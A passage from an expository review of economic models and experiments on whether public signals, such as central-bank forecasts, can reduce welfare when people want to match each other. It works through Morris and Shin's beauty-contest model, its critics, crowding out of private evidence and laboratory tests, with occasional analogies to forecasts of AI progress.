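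The guests' wish to match has little to do with this result. Guests who cared only about accuracy would also do better with the station alone, with an average squared miss of 0.333 rather than 0.375. Overweighting adds only about 0.014 in either case. The example therefore shows that a public signal's precision is a poor guide to its value when the signal shares errors with private evidence, but it adds little to the case that overreaction is harmful. It also doesn't support withholding forecasts altogether, since the average squared miss would be 0.5 with no forecast.

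Svensson answered the example in a footnote. He thought an ω of 1/2 was more sensible because a central bank would get that value by collecting and averaging many private signals. The signals' separate errors would cancel out, leaving only ½z. The combined estimate then cuts the average squared miss from 0.35 with the station alone to 0.2. It already uses the private evidence so well that each guest can ignore her own cousin.

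The less precise signal is better only if ω is above about 0.81. The disagreement is therefore about whether a public body's sources depend more heavily on conventional wisdom than people's own evidence does. Morris, Shin and Tong said that the right value of ω was open to debate, but they worried about central banks because a bank looks to markets for clues about the economy while also trying to shape what markets believe. The more it succeeds, the more it will "see merely its own reflection". Morris and Shin (2005) developed this concern in *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices*, arguing that market prices may then become worse at combining what many people know.

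Morris, Shin and Tong called for a more systematic study of correlated signals. Myatt and Wallace (2008) provided one in *On the Sources and Value of Information*. They described each signal by its accuracy and by the extent to which different people receive the same version of it. They measured performance by how far output strays from its natural level, rather than by how close actions are to θ. On that measure, a central bank should never withhold its information completely or state it with perfect clarity. Because the measure differs, the result does not directly answer Svensson, but it also goes against keeping silent.

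### When some people matter more than others

In *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, Murayama (2025) drops the assumption that everyone wants to match everyone else equally. In one example, two close colleagues want to match each other but not a newcomer to their team, who wants to match one of them. Because the colleagues care so much about matching, they rely heavily on the public signal, and its errors pull them away from the fundamental. The newcomer then has to choose between staying close to the fundamental and staying close to her colleague, and she can end up worse off than with no public signal.

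If a few such insiders have many followers, the followers' losses can outweigh the insiders' gains, even though Murayama counts successful matching as a benefit to the group. If everyone is equally keen to match, a public signal always helps by this measure, and it helps more the keener they are. A public signal about AI could do harm in the same way if a few leading companies watched each other closely while many smaller firms and governments tried to keep up with them.

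Even in these networks, the public signal has to be imprecise to do harm. In Murayama's example, the newcomer can lose from the public signal only if it is less than about 24% as precise as each private signal. The same limit applies to larger networks of this shape.

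## Whether acting together is valuable in itself

Matching is zero-sum in Morris and Shin's model, so what one person gains by matching others is offset by other people's losses. The group therefore gains nothing from the added similarity when people put too much weight on public information and act more alike.

Angeletos and Pavan call the term that cancels the gains from matching an "ad hoc externality". They considered how to derive a payoff with this term from a model of real financial markets an open question. Without the term, everyone would behave the same way, but the group's welfare would also depend on how closely their actions match, which can reverse the conclusion about overweighting.

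### How much matching a group should want

When everyone gives the public signal a weight of w, the average action misses θ by w times the public error. The average square of this *shared error* is w²/α. Each actor also differs from the average by 1 − w times a private error, and the average square of this *spread* is (1 − w)²/β. A higher w reduces the spread but increases the shared error. Suppose that the group's loss is

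A × w²/α + B × (1 − w)²/β

where A and B measure how much the shared error and the spread cost the group. The loss is lowest at

w* = α / (α + β(1 − r*)), with r* = 1 − A/B

This has the same form as the equilibrium weight, with r* in place of r. Angeletos and Pavan call r* the *socially optimal degree of coordination*. It is how strongly actors would have to want to match each other for their own choices to produce the best outcome for the group. Here "best" means the best that people could do by agreeing on a rule in advance, without later pooling their evidence. (If the wedding guests could pool what all their cousins said, they would know the temperature exactly.)

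In the 2002 model, A equals B, so r* is 0 and any positive r is too high. In general, from the group's point of view, people overreact to the public signal only if r is greater than r*. If r is less than r*, they react too little, even though they give the signal more weight than its accuracy justifies.

Angeletos and Pavan sort economies into three classes, according to whether people would choose well if they all knew θ and whether r equals r*. If both are true, more precise information of any kind helps, because people already use their evidence in the best way and could always recreate less precise evidence by adding noise. Farmers who must plant before they know next season's demand could be an example. Their r is negative because a large total harvest lowers the price, so they rely heavily on private evidence and their harvests vary a lot. In Angeletos and Pavan's model of such a market,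 this variation is exactly as large as it should be. In this class, a small gain in public precision is worth 1/(1 − r) times as much as an equal gain in private precision, which means it is worth more than the private gain when people want to match each other and less when they want to differ.

In the 2002 model and others of its class, people would choose well if they knew θ, but r differs from r*. A more precise public signal makes everyone's estimate of θ more accurate, which always helps in these models, but it also makes their errors more alike, which can do harm if r exceeds r*. Hellwig (2005) showed in *Heterogeneous Information and the Welfare Effects of Public Information Disclosures* that, in the notation used here, a more precise public signal can do harm only if 1 − r* is more than twice 1 − r.

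The 2002 result can therefore hold even if matching has some value to the group. With r at 3/4, harm remains possible as long as r* is below 1/2, but the public signal has to be less precise. If r* is 1/4, a small gain in the public signal's precision does harm only when that signal is less than a twelfth as precise as each private one, compared with an eighth when matching is worthless to the group.

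In the remaining class, people would choose badly even if they knew θ, and more precise information, public or private, can make things worse by helping them make those choices.

### Counting mismatch as a loss

The economist Michael Woodford objected to the 2002 model's welfare measure in *Central Bank Communication and Policy Effectiveness* (Woodford 2005), presented at the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole symposium in August 2005. He pointed out that individuals in the model care about both accuracy and matching, but the welfare measure counts only accuracy. He called this "highly debatable", because whatever makes people want to match each other may well also make a lack of coordination harmful to society.

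Woodford proposed averaging the individual losses instead, with each person's loss being 1 − r times the squared miss plus r times the average squared distance from everyone else. Two people's actions differ because of both their private errors, so the spread enters that distance twice. The group's loss becomes

(1 − r) × w²/α + (1 + r) × (1 − w)²/β

and r* is 2r/(1 + r), which is higher than r whenever r is between 0 and 1.

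With r at 3/4 and both precisions at 1, r* is 6/7 and the best weight on the public forecast is 0.875. The equilibrium weight is 0.8, so the guests should follow the forecast slightly more closely than they do. The difference raises the loss only from 0.22 to 0.23. If they all weighted the forecast purely by its accuracy, at 0.5, the loss would more than double to 0.50.

On Woodford's measure, a more precise public signal always helps. Even the poor forecast in the previous section, with α at 1/8, cuts the guests' loss from 1.75 to 1 because it makes them dress more alike.

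The choice between the two measures depends on why people want to match. A guest who feels out of place in the wrong coat is worse off and nobody else gains, so Woodford's measure fits. If the guests are competing for a single prize, as in Keynes's newspaper competition, one guest's gain is another's loss and the 2002 measure fits. A guest could have both motives, as could an AI company that wants its products to work with everyone else's and also wants to beat its rivals.

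Woodford also doubted that traders want to match each other's actions at all in the case that worried central bankers. If a trader has already decided what a bond is worth and then learns that others want to buy it, he may conclude that it is overpriced and sell. Actions would then be strategic substitutes, and traders would give the central bank's announcements too little weight. This objection is less persuasive for traders who plan to resell soon, since they profit from predicting what others will pay.

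### Firms that set prices

Matching need not be bad for society, even when a market imperfection is what makes people want to match. Hellwig's model of price setting is an example. Many firms each make a different product and must set a price before they know how much money households will have to spend. That amount is the fundamental here, and each firm has a private estimate of it and sees a public announcement. Because customers can switch to cheaper products, a firm wants its price close to the average.

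When firms act on different private estimates, their prices differ for no good reason. Customers then buy too much from firms that guessed low and too little from firms that guessed high. Each extra unit takes more labour to make than the last, so this uneven production wastes labour. A firm that relies on its private estimate also makes the average price harder for other firms to predict, and it has no reason to take this effect into account.

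The size of this loss depends on how readily customers switch between firms. In Hellwig's model, 1 − r* equals (1 − r)/ε, where ε is the percentage by which a firm's sales fall when its price rises by 1% relative to the others. If ε is 7 and the labour a firm needs grows with the square of its output, r is 3/4. If the firms' shared information, taken together, is as precise as each private estimate, the equilibrium weight on public evidence is again 0.8, but the best weight is 0.97.

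Public announcements always raise welfare in this model, but better private evidence can lower it. With the same values of ε and r, improving private estimates lowers welfare until they are nearly three times as precise as the public evidence, because at first it makes prices more dispersed. This reverses Morris and Shin's conclusions about the two kinds of evidence, although the firms respond to signals exactly as the wedding guests do. Woodford reports that Mauro Roca also found that public information is beneficial in a model of price setting that measures welfare by households' own preferences.

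### When only the average matters

Hellwig's model also contains a warning about public signals. A more precise announcement can make the economy's total output less stable, even while it raises welfare by bringing prices closer together. Total output depends on the average price, so the firms' separate errors cancel out and only the shared error affects it. Putting the equilibrium weight into w²/α gives the average square of that error:

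α / (α + β(1 − r))²

Without a public signal, the shared error is zero. Each guest may be wrong about the temperature, but in a large crowd with independent private errors the average guest is exactly right. Any imprecise public signal introduces a shared error. With r at 3/4 and β at 1, this error rises to 0.89 when α is 1/8 and peaks at 1 when α is 1/4. It then falls to 0.64 when α is 1, and approaches zero only as the public signal becomes perfect. The peak always comes at α = β(1 − r), where people give the public signal half the weight.

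A stronger wish to match raises the peak and moves it towards less precise signals. But even people with no wish to match would share an error after seeing a public signal, so overweighting makes the problem worse but isn't its only cause.

The shared error matters most to an observer who uses the average action as evidence, such as the central bank that Morris and Shin (2005) worried about, which gets information from market prices that it has influenced. In the simple model, an observer who knew the public signal and its weight could subtract its influence and recover θ. In practice the observer would have to estimate that weight, and a small mistake would greatly distort the estimate of θ if the public signal had most of the weight.

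The result also depends heavily on private errors being independent. Suppose the cousins' errors have a correlation of 0.8, because most of them live in the same valley. Without a forecast, the average guest's squared error is now 0.8 instead of zero. An equally precise, independent forecast reduces it to about 0.5, even with r at 3/4. In this example, the forecast improves the average whenever the correlation between the cousins' errors is above about 0.54. A public signal therefore does less harm than the basic formula suggests when the members of a crowd have all learned from the same few places.

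The table compares these measures of welfare for r = 3/4 and β = 1. The best weights assume that α is also 1. The equilibrium weight is 0.8 in every row.

| What counts as a loss for the group | Socially optimal degree of coordination (r*) | Best weight on the public signal | When a small gain in public precision does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the average action's error | No lower limit | 0 | α below 1/4 |
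| Each person's error (the 2002 model) | 0 | 0.50 | α below 1/8 |
| Each person's error and mismatch | 0.86 | 0.875 | Never |
| Unstable output and dispersed prices (ε = 7) | 0.96 | 0.97 | Never |

### When people would choose badly even with full information

People may also respond wrongly to the fundamental itself. Angeletos and Pavan consider investors whose returns rise when others invest more, as might happen in a new industry where firms learn from each other. The return on each unit of investment is (1 − r)θ plus r times average investment, with r below 1/2. If everyone knew θ, each investor would invest θ, which is too little because investors ignore the benefit to others. When r is 1/4, the best level for the group is 1.5θ.

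Investors in this model want to match each other less than they should, since r* is 2r. They therefore underreact to the public signal, even though its errors make total investment swing. With r at 1/4 and equally precise signals, they put 0.57 of their total weight on the public signal. The best rule would put 0.67 on it and make investment respond 50% more strongly to the two signals together. A more precise public signal raises welfare, partly because it encourages investors to respond more strongly when θ is high.

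More information does harm when people already respond too strongly. In another of Angeletos and Pavan's examples, a share λ of one source of profit comes at other people's expense. A newly discovered gold field could be such a case if much of what one prospector digs up would otherwise have gone to another. Investors who knew the size of this profit would respond to it in full, but the best response for the group is only 1 − λ of that. If λ is 3/4, the best response is a quarter of the full one. Investors who know nothing about the profit don't respond to it at all, so they fall short by a quarter of the full response, while fully informed investors overshoot by three-quarters.

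Any information about this profit, public or private, therefore lowers welfare when λ is above 1/2. The investors have no wish to match each other (r and r* are both 0), so overweighting doesn't cause the harm. A more precise signal would do just as much damage if each investor received it in secret.

Angeletos, Iovino and La'O (2011), in *Cycles, Gaps, and the Social Value of Information*, examined how much this matters in a model of a whole economy. If booms and recessions come from changes in technology and tastes, more precise information always raises welfare, however much firms want to match each other. If they come from changes in firms' power to charge high prices, more precise information can lower welfare, because it helps firms make changes in output that harm society. But it also reduces uncertainty and so raises average output, which is too low in such an economy, so the overall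 effect is harmful only if that power is modest on average. When Angeletos and colleagues matched the mix of causes in their model to published estimates for the United States, more precise information raised welfare.

The answer can also depend on whose welfare counts. Angeletos and Pavan studied industries with many small firms and counted only the firms' total profits. A more precise public signal always raises those profits when the firms compete by setting prices, but it can lower them when the firms compete by choosing quantities and their wish to differ from one another is strong enough (r below −1). In that case, each firm would like the others to rely more on private evidence, so that they do not all raise output at once.

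### When an actor's position makes it over-respond

These models all treat actors as interchangeable, but in Murayama's network model, the weight an actor gives to the public signal depends on its position in the network. This weight is the one it would give if it cared only about accuracy, multiplied by its *centrality*. Centrality counts the actors it wants to match, the actors they want to match, and so on, with each further step counting less. Like Woodford, Murayama treats mismatch as a loss, which in the symmetric models meant that people reacted too little.

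In Murayama's numerical example, the two close colleagues each put a weight of 0.95 on matching the other, while the newcomer puts a weight of 0.2 on matching the colleague she follows. Private signals are 19 times as precise as the public one, so someone who cared only about accuracy would give the public signal a weight of 0.05. The colleagues' centrality of about 10 raises the weight each of them gives it to 0.51.

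If the two colleagues were alone, this weight would be too low, and the best weight for them would be 0.67. With the newcomer present, the best weight for the colleague she follows falls to 0.47. He now over-responds because he ignores the loss his errors cause her.

The public signal leaves the newcomer worse off in this example, but the three together still gain. If the same two colleagues had seven or more followers like the newcomer, the group as a whole would lose.

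Murayama also considers an actor on the edge of the network who can choose whether to publish her own signal. She may keep it to herself, even when publishing it would make the group better off, because the insiders would rely on it too heavily and she would have to cope with their errors.

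## How a public signal displaces independent evidence

In Morris and Shin's 2002 model, everyone receives a private signal without effort or expense, and nobody can change its precision. In practice, gathering evidence takes time or money. For example, an AI company that wants its own view of the pace of progress has to build and run tests. A public signal can give people less reason to do this work, and economists call the resulting fall in private evidence *crowding out*.

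### Why private evidence becomes less worthwhile

Suppose a guest could make her private signal slightly more precise by phoning a second cousin. The more she relies on that signal, the more she gains, and a forecast makes her rely on it less. In the notation used here, *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* gives the value to her of a small gain in private precision, per unit, as

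[(1 − r) / (α + (1 − r)β)]²

If β is 1 and there is no forecast, this value is 1 for any r. An equally precise forecast reduces it to 0.25 for guests who care only about accuracy, and to 0.04 if r is 3/4. It falls further in the second case because a guest who strongly wants to match the others gains little from a cousin whom none of them has heard.

Now suppose that each unit of private precision costs the same amount, c. Guests gather evidence until another unit is worth only c, so

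β = 1/√c − α/(1 − r)

until β reaches zero. Each unit of public precision displaces 1/(1 − r) units of private precision. When r is 0, it displaces one unit, and the guests end up exactly as well informed as before. When r is 3/4, it displaces four, and they end up knowing less. The table shows what happens when r is 3/4 and c is 1. The total loss is the average squared miss times 1 − r, which is its weight in the guests' payoffs, plus what they spend on evidence.

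| Precision of the forecast (α) | Private precision each guest gathers (β) | Average squared miss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1/8 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.13 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

A forecast with a precision of 1/4 quadruples the average squared error, but the guests are still better off because none of them spent the evening phoning around for information. Colombo and Femminis (2007) found in *The Social Value of Public Information with Costly Information Acquisition* that, however much people want to match each other, a more precise public signal raises welfare as long as the extra precision costs no more than extra private precision would.

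The result is different for a bystander, who suffers from the guests' errors but does not pay their phone bills. Only the squared error matters to the bystander, so the forecast does harm unless it is at least as precise as the cousins were. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* also calculates welfare without the cost of evidence. On that measure, if each unit of precision costs the same, a more precise public signal can lower welfare at any r above zero. People outside AI companies who have to live with those companies' misjudgements are in roughly the bystander's position.

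### How the cost of evidence changes the answer

*Information Acquisition and Welfare* (Colombo, Femminis and Pavan, 2014) compares the amount of evidence people gather with the amount that would be best for the group. A public signal leads people to gather less evidence of their own, which reduces the signal's value if they already gather too little and increases it if they gather too much.

In the 2002 model, people can gather either too much private evidence or too little. A guest has a reason to gather too much because better evidence helps her match the others more closely, and that part of her gain comes at their expense. She also has a reason to gather too little, because she ignores a benefit to the group. If everyone had better private evidence, they would all rely less on the forecast, which they overweight. The formulas imply that people gather too much when the public signal has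 less than half the weight, and too little when it has more.

In the 2002 model, a small gain in public precision does harm only when the public signal has less than half the weight. In that range people gather too much independent evidence, so crowding out reduces wasted effort. This explains why Colombo and colleagues found that crowding out can turn the value of public information from negative to positive in this model, but never the reverse.

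How much crowding out helps depends on how the effort needed for each further unit of evidence changes as people gather more. If it stays constant, more public precision always raises welfare. If it rises in proportion to the amount already gathered, more public precision can lower welfare once r exceeds 3/4, according to *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information*. The more steeply the effort rises, the less people adjust how much evidence they gather, and the closer this threshold comes to the 1/2 of the original model.

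A constant cost per unit of evidence is also the worst case for a publisher who does not know what private evidence costs. For a given amount of evidence and a given cost of the last unit, the total cost is highest if every earlier unit cost as much as the last. More precise public information always helps when the unit cost is constant, so a publisher planning for the worst case would publish even when private evidence is costly.

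These results assume that each further unit of evidence costs at least as much as the one before. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2022) instead assumes that the cost of evidence is proportional to how much it reduces *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. Every doubling of an actor's total precision, α + β, then costs the same, so each further unit costs less than the last. Under this assumption, more public precision can do harm once r exceeds about 0.38, whereas in the 2002 model it could do none at that level.

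Suppose that r is 1/2 and that the cost of evidence leads actors to stop gathering it when public precision, α, reaches 0.5. When α is 0.48, Ui's formulas imply that each actor still gathers private evidence with a precision of 0.24, and the average squared miss is 1.5. Raising α to 0.5 eliminates all the private evidence and increases the average squared miss to 2. The total loss, including the cost of evidence, rises from 0.95 to 1. Each added unit of public precision displaces 12 units of private precision, compared with two if every unit of private precision cost the same.

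The displacement is so large because an actor who gathers less evidence faces a higher price for each unit she still gathers, which gives her a reason to cut back further. When r is 3/4, there is a range of α in which either everyone or nobody might gather evidence, depending on what they expect each other to do. At the top of this range, the average squared miss is twice as large if nobody gathers evidence as it is if everyone does.

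In the example with an r of 1/2, a better public signal does harm only when α is between 0.48 and 0.5. Below that range, the effort it saves outweighs the loss of accuracy, and above it there is no private evidence left to lose. But falling costs may be realistic for an AI company, since a good test is expensive to build and cheap to run again on the next model.

### Paying attention to what others read

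People may also neglect free evidence because reading it takes attention. *Double overreaction in beauty-contests with information acquisition* (Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand, 2019) models people who divide a fixed amount of attention between two sources. A person who gives a source less attention adds more error of her own when reading it.

A wish to match others makes people give more weight to the source whose errors everyone shares, as in the 2002 model. They also pay more attention to that source, so they read it more precisely, which gives them a further reason to rely on it. Baeriswyl and colleagues call this a *double overreaction*.

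In the experiment, the first source had a shared error with a variance of 2. A reader who ignored this source added a personal error with a variance of 1, and a reader who gave it full attention added none. The second source had no shared error, but each reader's personal error had a variance of 1 with full attention and 2 with no attention.

Someone who cared only about accuracy should have given all her attention to the second source and put a weight of 0.25 on the first. With the experiment's r of 0.85, the best strategy was to give all attention to the first source and put a weight of 0.87 on it. If attention had stayed on the second source, the wish to match would have raised the weight on the first only to 0.43. More than two-thirds of the predicted increase came from the shift in attention.

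The 144 participants, mostly students in Strasbourg, played in groups of six. Each person played two of three games, with 15 rounds per game. Participants were paid for accuracy in all three games and also for matching in two of them. In one of those two, the experimenters fixed how precisely participants could read each source.

| Game | Attention to the shared source: predicted | Observed | Weight on the shared source: predicted | Observed |
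|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy and matching | 1 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy and matching, no choice of attention | – | – | 0.87 | 0.68 |

When people were paid to match each other, their attention to the shared source more than doubled. They also gave that source more weight, but the increase was less than half of what was predicted. Baeriswyl and colleagues traced the causes of the shortfall using participants' reports of what they expected the others to do. In the game where participants were paid to match and could choose how to divide their attention, the weight was 0.23 lower than predicted. Too little attention to the shared source accounted for about 0.10 of this, and underestimating how closely the others would follow it accounted for about 0.14. Small errors in the other direction offset part of these effects. Most participants seemed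 to reason no more than two steps ahead.

The experiment is better evidence for the direction of both effects than for their size. Small departures from the best strategy reduced participants' payoffs only slightly, so they had little incentive to correct them. When they had no reason to match anyone, they still gave the shared source a third of their attention, although the theory predicts none.

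### Learning from a market that follows you

Crowding out is a particular problem for an institution that wants to learn from the people it informs. In a 2004 speech, Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, said that if a central bank explained its views clearly, markets would price assets more efficiently and investors' expectations would move closer to the bank's own. Morris and Shin agreed that expectations would move closer to the bank's, and for that reason doubted that pricing would become more efficient.

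Their argument draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that prices combine scraps of knowledge that no central office could collect. A corner shopkeeper cannot forecast the economy as well as a central bank, but she knows her own customers better. If thousands of shopkeepers set their prices by what they see, the bank can learn from those prices, but it learns less if they follow its forecast instead. Morris, Shin and Tong raised the same concern in their reply to Svensson.

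Morris and Shin illustrated this with Keynes's newspaper competition. Suppose a widely followed authority announces which faces are prettiest. Readers who want to pick the popular faces then have little reason to study the photographs, so the vote reveals almost nothing about which faces they would have found prettiest on their own.

An observer who knew how much weight people gave a forecast could correct for simple overweighting, but could not recover evidence that people had stopped gathering. When r is 3/4, c is 1 and the forecast has a precision of 1/4, every guest dresses for exactly the temperature in the forecast. If the couple who issued the forecast asked a hundred guests how warm the evening would be, they would hear only their own forecast repeated. Similarly, a government that published a confident forecast of AI progress could not safely treat companies' later spending plans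 as independent confirmation.

Morris and Shin warned that improving the bank's forecasts might make this problem worse, because people would follow a more authoritative bank more closely. They called this one aspect of a "paradox of transparency".

Morris and Shin cite evidence that markets pay special attention to what a central bank watches. In October 1979, the Federal Reserve began to emphasise the growth of the money stock, for which it already published weekly figures. Over the next three years, the variance of changes in the three-month Treasury bill rate around the weekly announcements was more than thirty times what it had been in the previous two years. Morris and Shin also cite two official surveys of the American labour market that track its condition about equally well. Financial markets react much more to the survey of company payrolls, which the Federal Reserve is known to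 favour.

Neither case shows that traders wanted to match each other. If the Federal Reserve was setting policy by the money stock, the figures had become better evidence about future interest rates, so even a trader who cared only about accuracy should have reacted more strongly to them. The cases also don't show that the central bank learned less from markets afterwards. Morris and Shin called their own argument "conjectural and speculative".

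### Public signals made from people's behaviour

A market price is itself a public signal, formed by what traders do. Avdjiev, McGuire and Tarashev (2012), in *The Social Value of Policy Signals*, studied how this affects the case for official announcements. In their model, which builds on that of Allen and colleagues, traders with private signals buy an asset to resell it soon. Others trade for unrelated reasons, such as a sudden need for cash, and this *noise trading* also pushes the price away from the asset's true value.

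If traders on separate islands cannot see each other's prices, an imprecise official announcement can move prices further from the truth, as in the 2002 model. This happens only if public information is much less precise than the private evidence it displaces in traders' decisions and there is little noise trading. With more noise trading, the announcement would do more good by helping traders distinguish noise from information.

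In a market with a single visible price, the two conditions cannot both hold. If there is little noise trading, the price reveals much of what traders privately know, so public information is already precise. In this model, an official announcement therefore always brings prices closer to the truth, even if it comes late and the authority is poorly informed. Avdjiev and colleagues suggest that authorities should also publish data on traders' aggregate positions. They argue that investors misjudged the risks of complex mortgage-related products before the 2008 financial crisis partly because they could not see the market as a whole.

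The model is a better answer to the concern about overweighting than to the concern about crowding out, because its traders are given their private signals. If they had to gather evidence themselves, a price that revealed what others knew would give them less reason to do so. AI companies that keep their test results confidential are also more like the separate islands, unless share prices or some other visible measure combines what they know.

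## What laboratory experiments and central-bank data show

The wedding guests give the forecast a weight of 0.8 if each guest thinks through what the others will do, what they expect her to do, and so on without end. Economists have tested whether people reason this way by turning the guests' problem into a number game and paying students to play it.

### Two players and two hints

Cornand and Heinemann (2010) report the basic experiment in *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information*. They recruited 288 people, mostly students in Strasbourg, and paired them at random in each round. For each pair, a computer drew a secret number, the fundamental, between 50 and 450. Both players saw one shared hint, and each also saw a private hint. Every hint lay within 10 of the secret number, with all values in that range equally likely, so the hints were equally precise. Each player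 then chose a number.

When r was 1/2, each player began the round with 200 points and lost the square of the distance between her choice and the secret number, plus the square of the distance between her choice and her partner's. For other values of r, the two distances counted differently. The experimenters left out the 2002 model's reward for matching better than others, which does not affect the predicted weights. After each round, each player saw the secret number, her partner's choice and her own score.

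*Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2015) also reports results for r = 3/4. The table shows the average weight that players gave the shared hint in the later rounds. Players who weighted hints only by accuracy would give it 0.5 in every row.

| Coordination motive (r) | Observed weight on the shared hint | Equilibrium weight |
|---|---|---|
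| 0 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 1/2 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 3/4 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

Players who were paid only for accuracy weighted the hints almost perfectly. As matching other players became more important, players put more weight on the shared hint, but the increase was smaller than the theory predicts. When r, the weight on matching, was 1/4, the increase was too small to distinguish from zero. Thirty rounds of practice did not bring players closer to equilibrium when r was 1/4 or 1/2.

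When r was 1, two partners could earn a perfect score by both copying the shared hint. Players who played this game early in the experiment copied the hint exactly in only 35% of choices, although they moved towards it over ten rounds. Those who played it at the end copied the hint 61% of the time.

The experiment gave players little reason to find the exact equilibrium. If r is 1/2 and a player's partner gives the shared hint the observed weight of 0.56, the player's best reply is to give it 0.64. Using 0.56 instead loses her, on average, less than one point out of 200, worth about a fifth of a cent at the experiment's exchange rate. The results are therefore good evidence that people overweight public signals, but weaker evidence of how they would behave with a lot of money at stake.

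### What players believed about each other

In another part of the experiment, Cornand and Heinemann asked players to estimate the secret number and then to guess their partner's estimate. The correct weight on the shared hint is 0.5 for the first task and rises to 0.75 for the second because the partner has also seen that hint.

Players who had not yet played a matching game used weights of 0.49 and 0.57. They read their own evidence correctly but underestimated how much the shared hint revealed about their partner's opinion. Players who answered after 40 rounds of matching games came much closer, with weights of 0.53 and 0.72. In a closing questionnaire, 38% of participants wrote, unprompted, that the shared hint was the better guide to the other player's decision.

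This misjudgement explains only part of the shortfall. Cornand and Heinemann calculated what each group would have done if its members had made this mistake but otherwise reasoned without limit. When r is 1/2, the players who gave their beliefs early would have chosen an average weight of about 0.59. They actually chose 0.54, and the equilibrium weight is 0.67. In 22 of the 24 groups, players relied on their private hints more than the calculation implied.

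### How many steps people think ahead

Players may also stop reasoning after a step or two. A player who thinks one step ahead assumes that everyone else goes by accuracy alone, and so chooses a weight of 0.69 when r is 3/4. The observed average was 0.66. When r was 1/4 or 1/2, players on average fell short of one step.

Players varied widely around these averages. When r was 3/4, about 22% weighted the two hints roughly equally, and another 22% chose weights between that and the weight for thinking one step ahead. About 12% ignored their private hint, and only 3% were close to the equilibrium weight.

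Limited reasoning can remove the harm that a poor public signal does in equilibrium. The table shows the effect of limited reasoning in the 2002 model with r = 3/4 and β = 1. With these values, the average squared miss is 1 without a public signal.

| How far people think ahead | Weight when α = 1/8 | Average squared miss | Weight when α = 1 | Average squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore the others | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
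| One step | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Two steps | 0.23 | 1.03 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Without end (equilibrium) | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The forecast with a precision of 1/8 does harm in equilibrium, but it leaves the guests slightly better off if they think only one step ahead.

The same is true for any values of α, β and r, because a public signal is worse than none only at more than twice its accuracy-only weight. A person who thinks one step ahead multiplies the accuracy-only weight by

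1 + rβ/(α + β)

which is always less than 2. Cornand and Heinemann also proved that any gain in the public signal's precision helps such people.

A second step makes harm possible again. The multiplier is then 1 + q + q², where q is rβ/(α + β), and it exceeds 2 once q is above about 0.62. Even if r is close to 1, this happens only if private signals are more than 1.6 times as precise as the public one. A small gain in public precision does harm only if r is above 0.6 and private signals are at least five times as precise as the public one.

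A few sophisticated people could also restore the harm, because they lose more from a slightly more precise public signal than people who think one step ahead gain. Cornand and Heinemann tested this by putting the mixtures of players from their experiment into the 2002 model. More precise public information always helped, mainly because many players used weights that matched no level of reasoning, such as trusting their private signal more than the equally precise public one. Without those players, a small gain in public precision could do harm if r was above 3/4 and private signals were more than 20 times as precise as the public one.

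Limited reasoning is less reassuring if the group benefits from matching, as in Woodford's version of the model. People who think only one step ahead then rely too much on their private signals. More precise private signals can make this worse when r is above 0.6 and private signals are less than three times as precise as the public one, because people then rely on them even more.

### When people misjudge how good a signal is

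All these calculations assume that people know how much weight a signal deserves based on its accuracy alone. This was easy to work out in the Strasbourg experiment because the hints were equally precise. *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests* (Baeriswyl and Cornand, 2015) made it harder to work out by varying the precision of the shared hint.

The 108 participants, mostly students in Lyon, played in groups of six. Each private hint was within 10 of the secret number, and the shared hint was within 5, 10 or 20, depending on the stage. In each round, participants estimated the secret number and then chose a number in a matching game. The table shows the weights they gave the shared hint.

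| Largest error in the shared hint | Estimate: correct weight | Observed | Matching, r = 1/2: equilibrium | Observed | Matching, r = 0.85: equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

The correct weights are extreme because the errors had fixed limits. If the shared hint can be off by 20 and is less than 10 away from the private hint, it rules out no number that the private hint allows, so its correct weight is zero. Participants still gave the poor hint an average weight of 0.36 when estimating the number, and they gave the good hint too little weight. Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern when people judged weak and strong clues on their own.

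In the matching game, participants gave the poor hint even more weight than the equilibrium predicts. Baeriswyl and Cornand showed that one or two steps of reasoning could explain this if it started from the participants' own mistaken estimates. When r was 1/2, for example, a single step from those estimates gives a weight of 0.49, close to the observed 0.48.

These weights were probably high enough to do harm. If everyone had used the average weight in every round, the average squared miss would have been about 55 when r was 0.85 and 40 when r was 1/2, compared with 33 for someone who ignored the poor hint and repeated her private one. In Morris and Shin's model, this harm can't occur when r is 1/2, so in that case it came from misjudging the hint's precision as well as from wanting to match. When participants were only estimating the secret number, the same calculation gives 31, so the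 poor hint still helped slightly.

*The predominant role of signal precision in experimental beauty contest* (Cornand and Baeriswyl, 2014), an earlier version of the Lyon study, reports that Dale and Morgan (2012) found participants gave an inaccurate public signal so much weight that it reduced welfare. Dale and Morgan attributed this to participants' dislike of choosing values at or near the ends of the available range.

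A similar habit may explain part of the Lyon result. Participants had to choose a number between their two hints, so anyone who clicked at random would have given the shared hint an average weight of 0.5. Careless choices would pull the average weight toward 0.5, raising it when the shared hint was poor and lowering it when the hint was good. Baeriswyl and Cornand replied that participants often chose the ends of the range. But they also noted in the earlier version that participants chose the middle more often when the shared hint was poor than when it was good.

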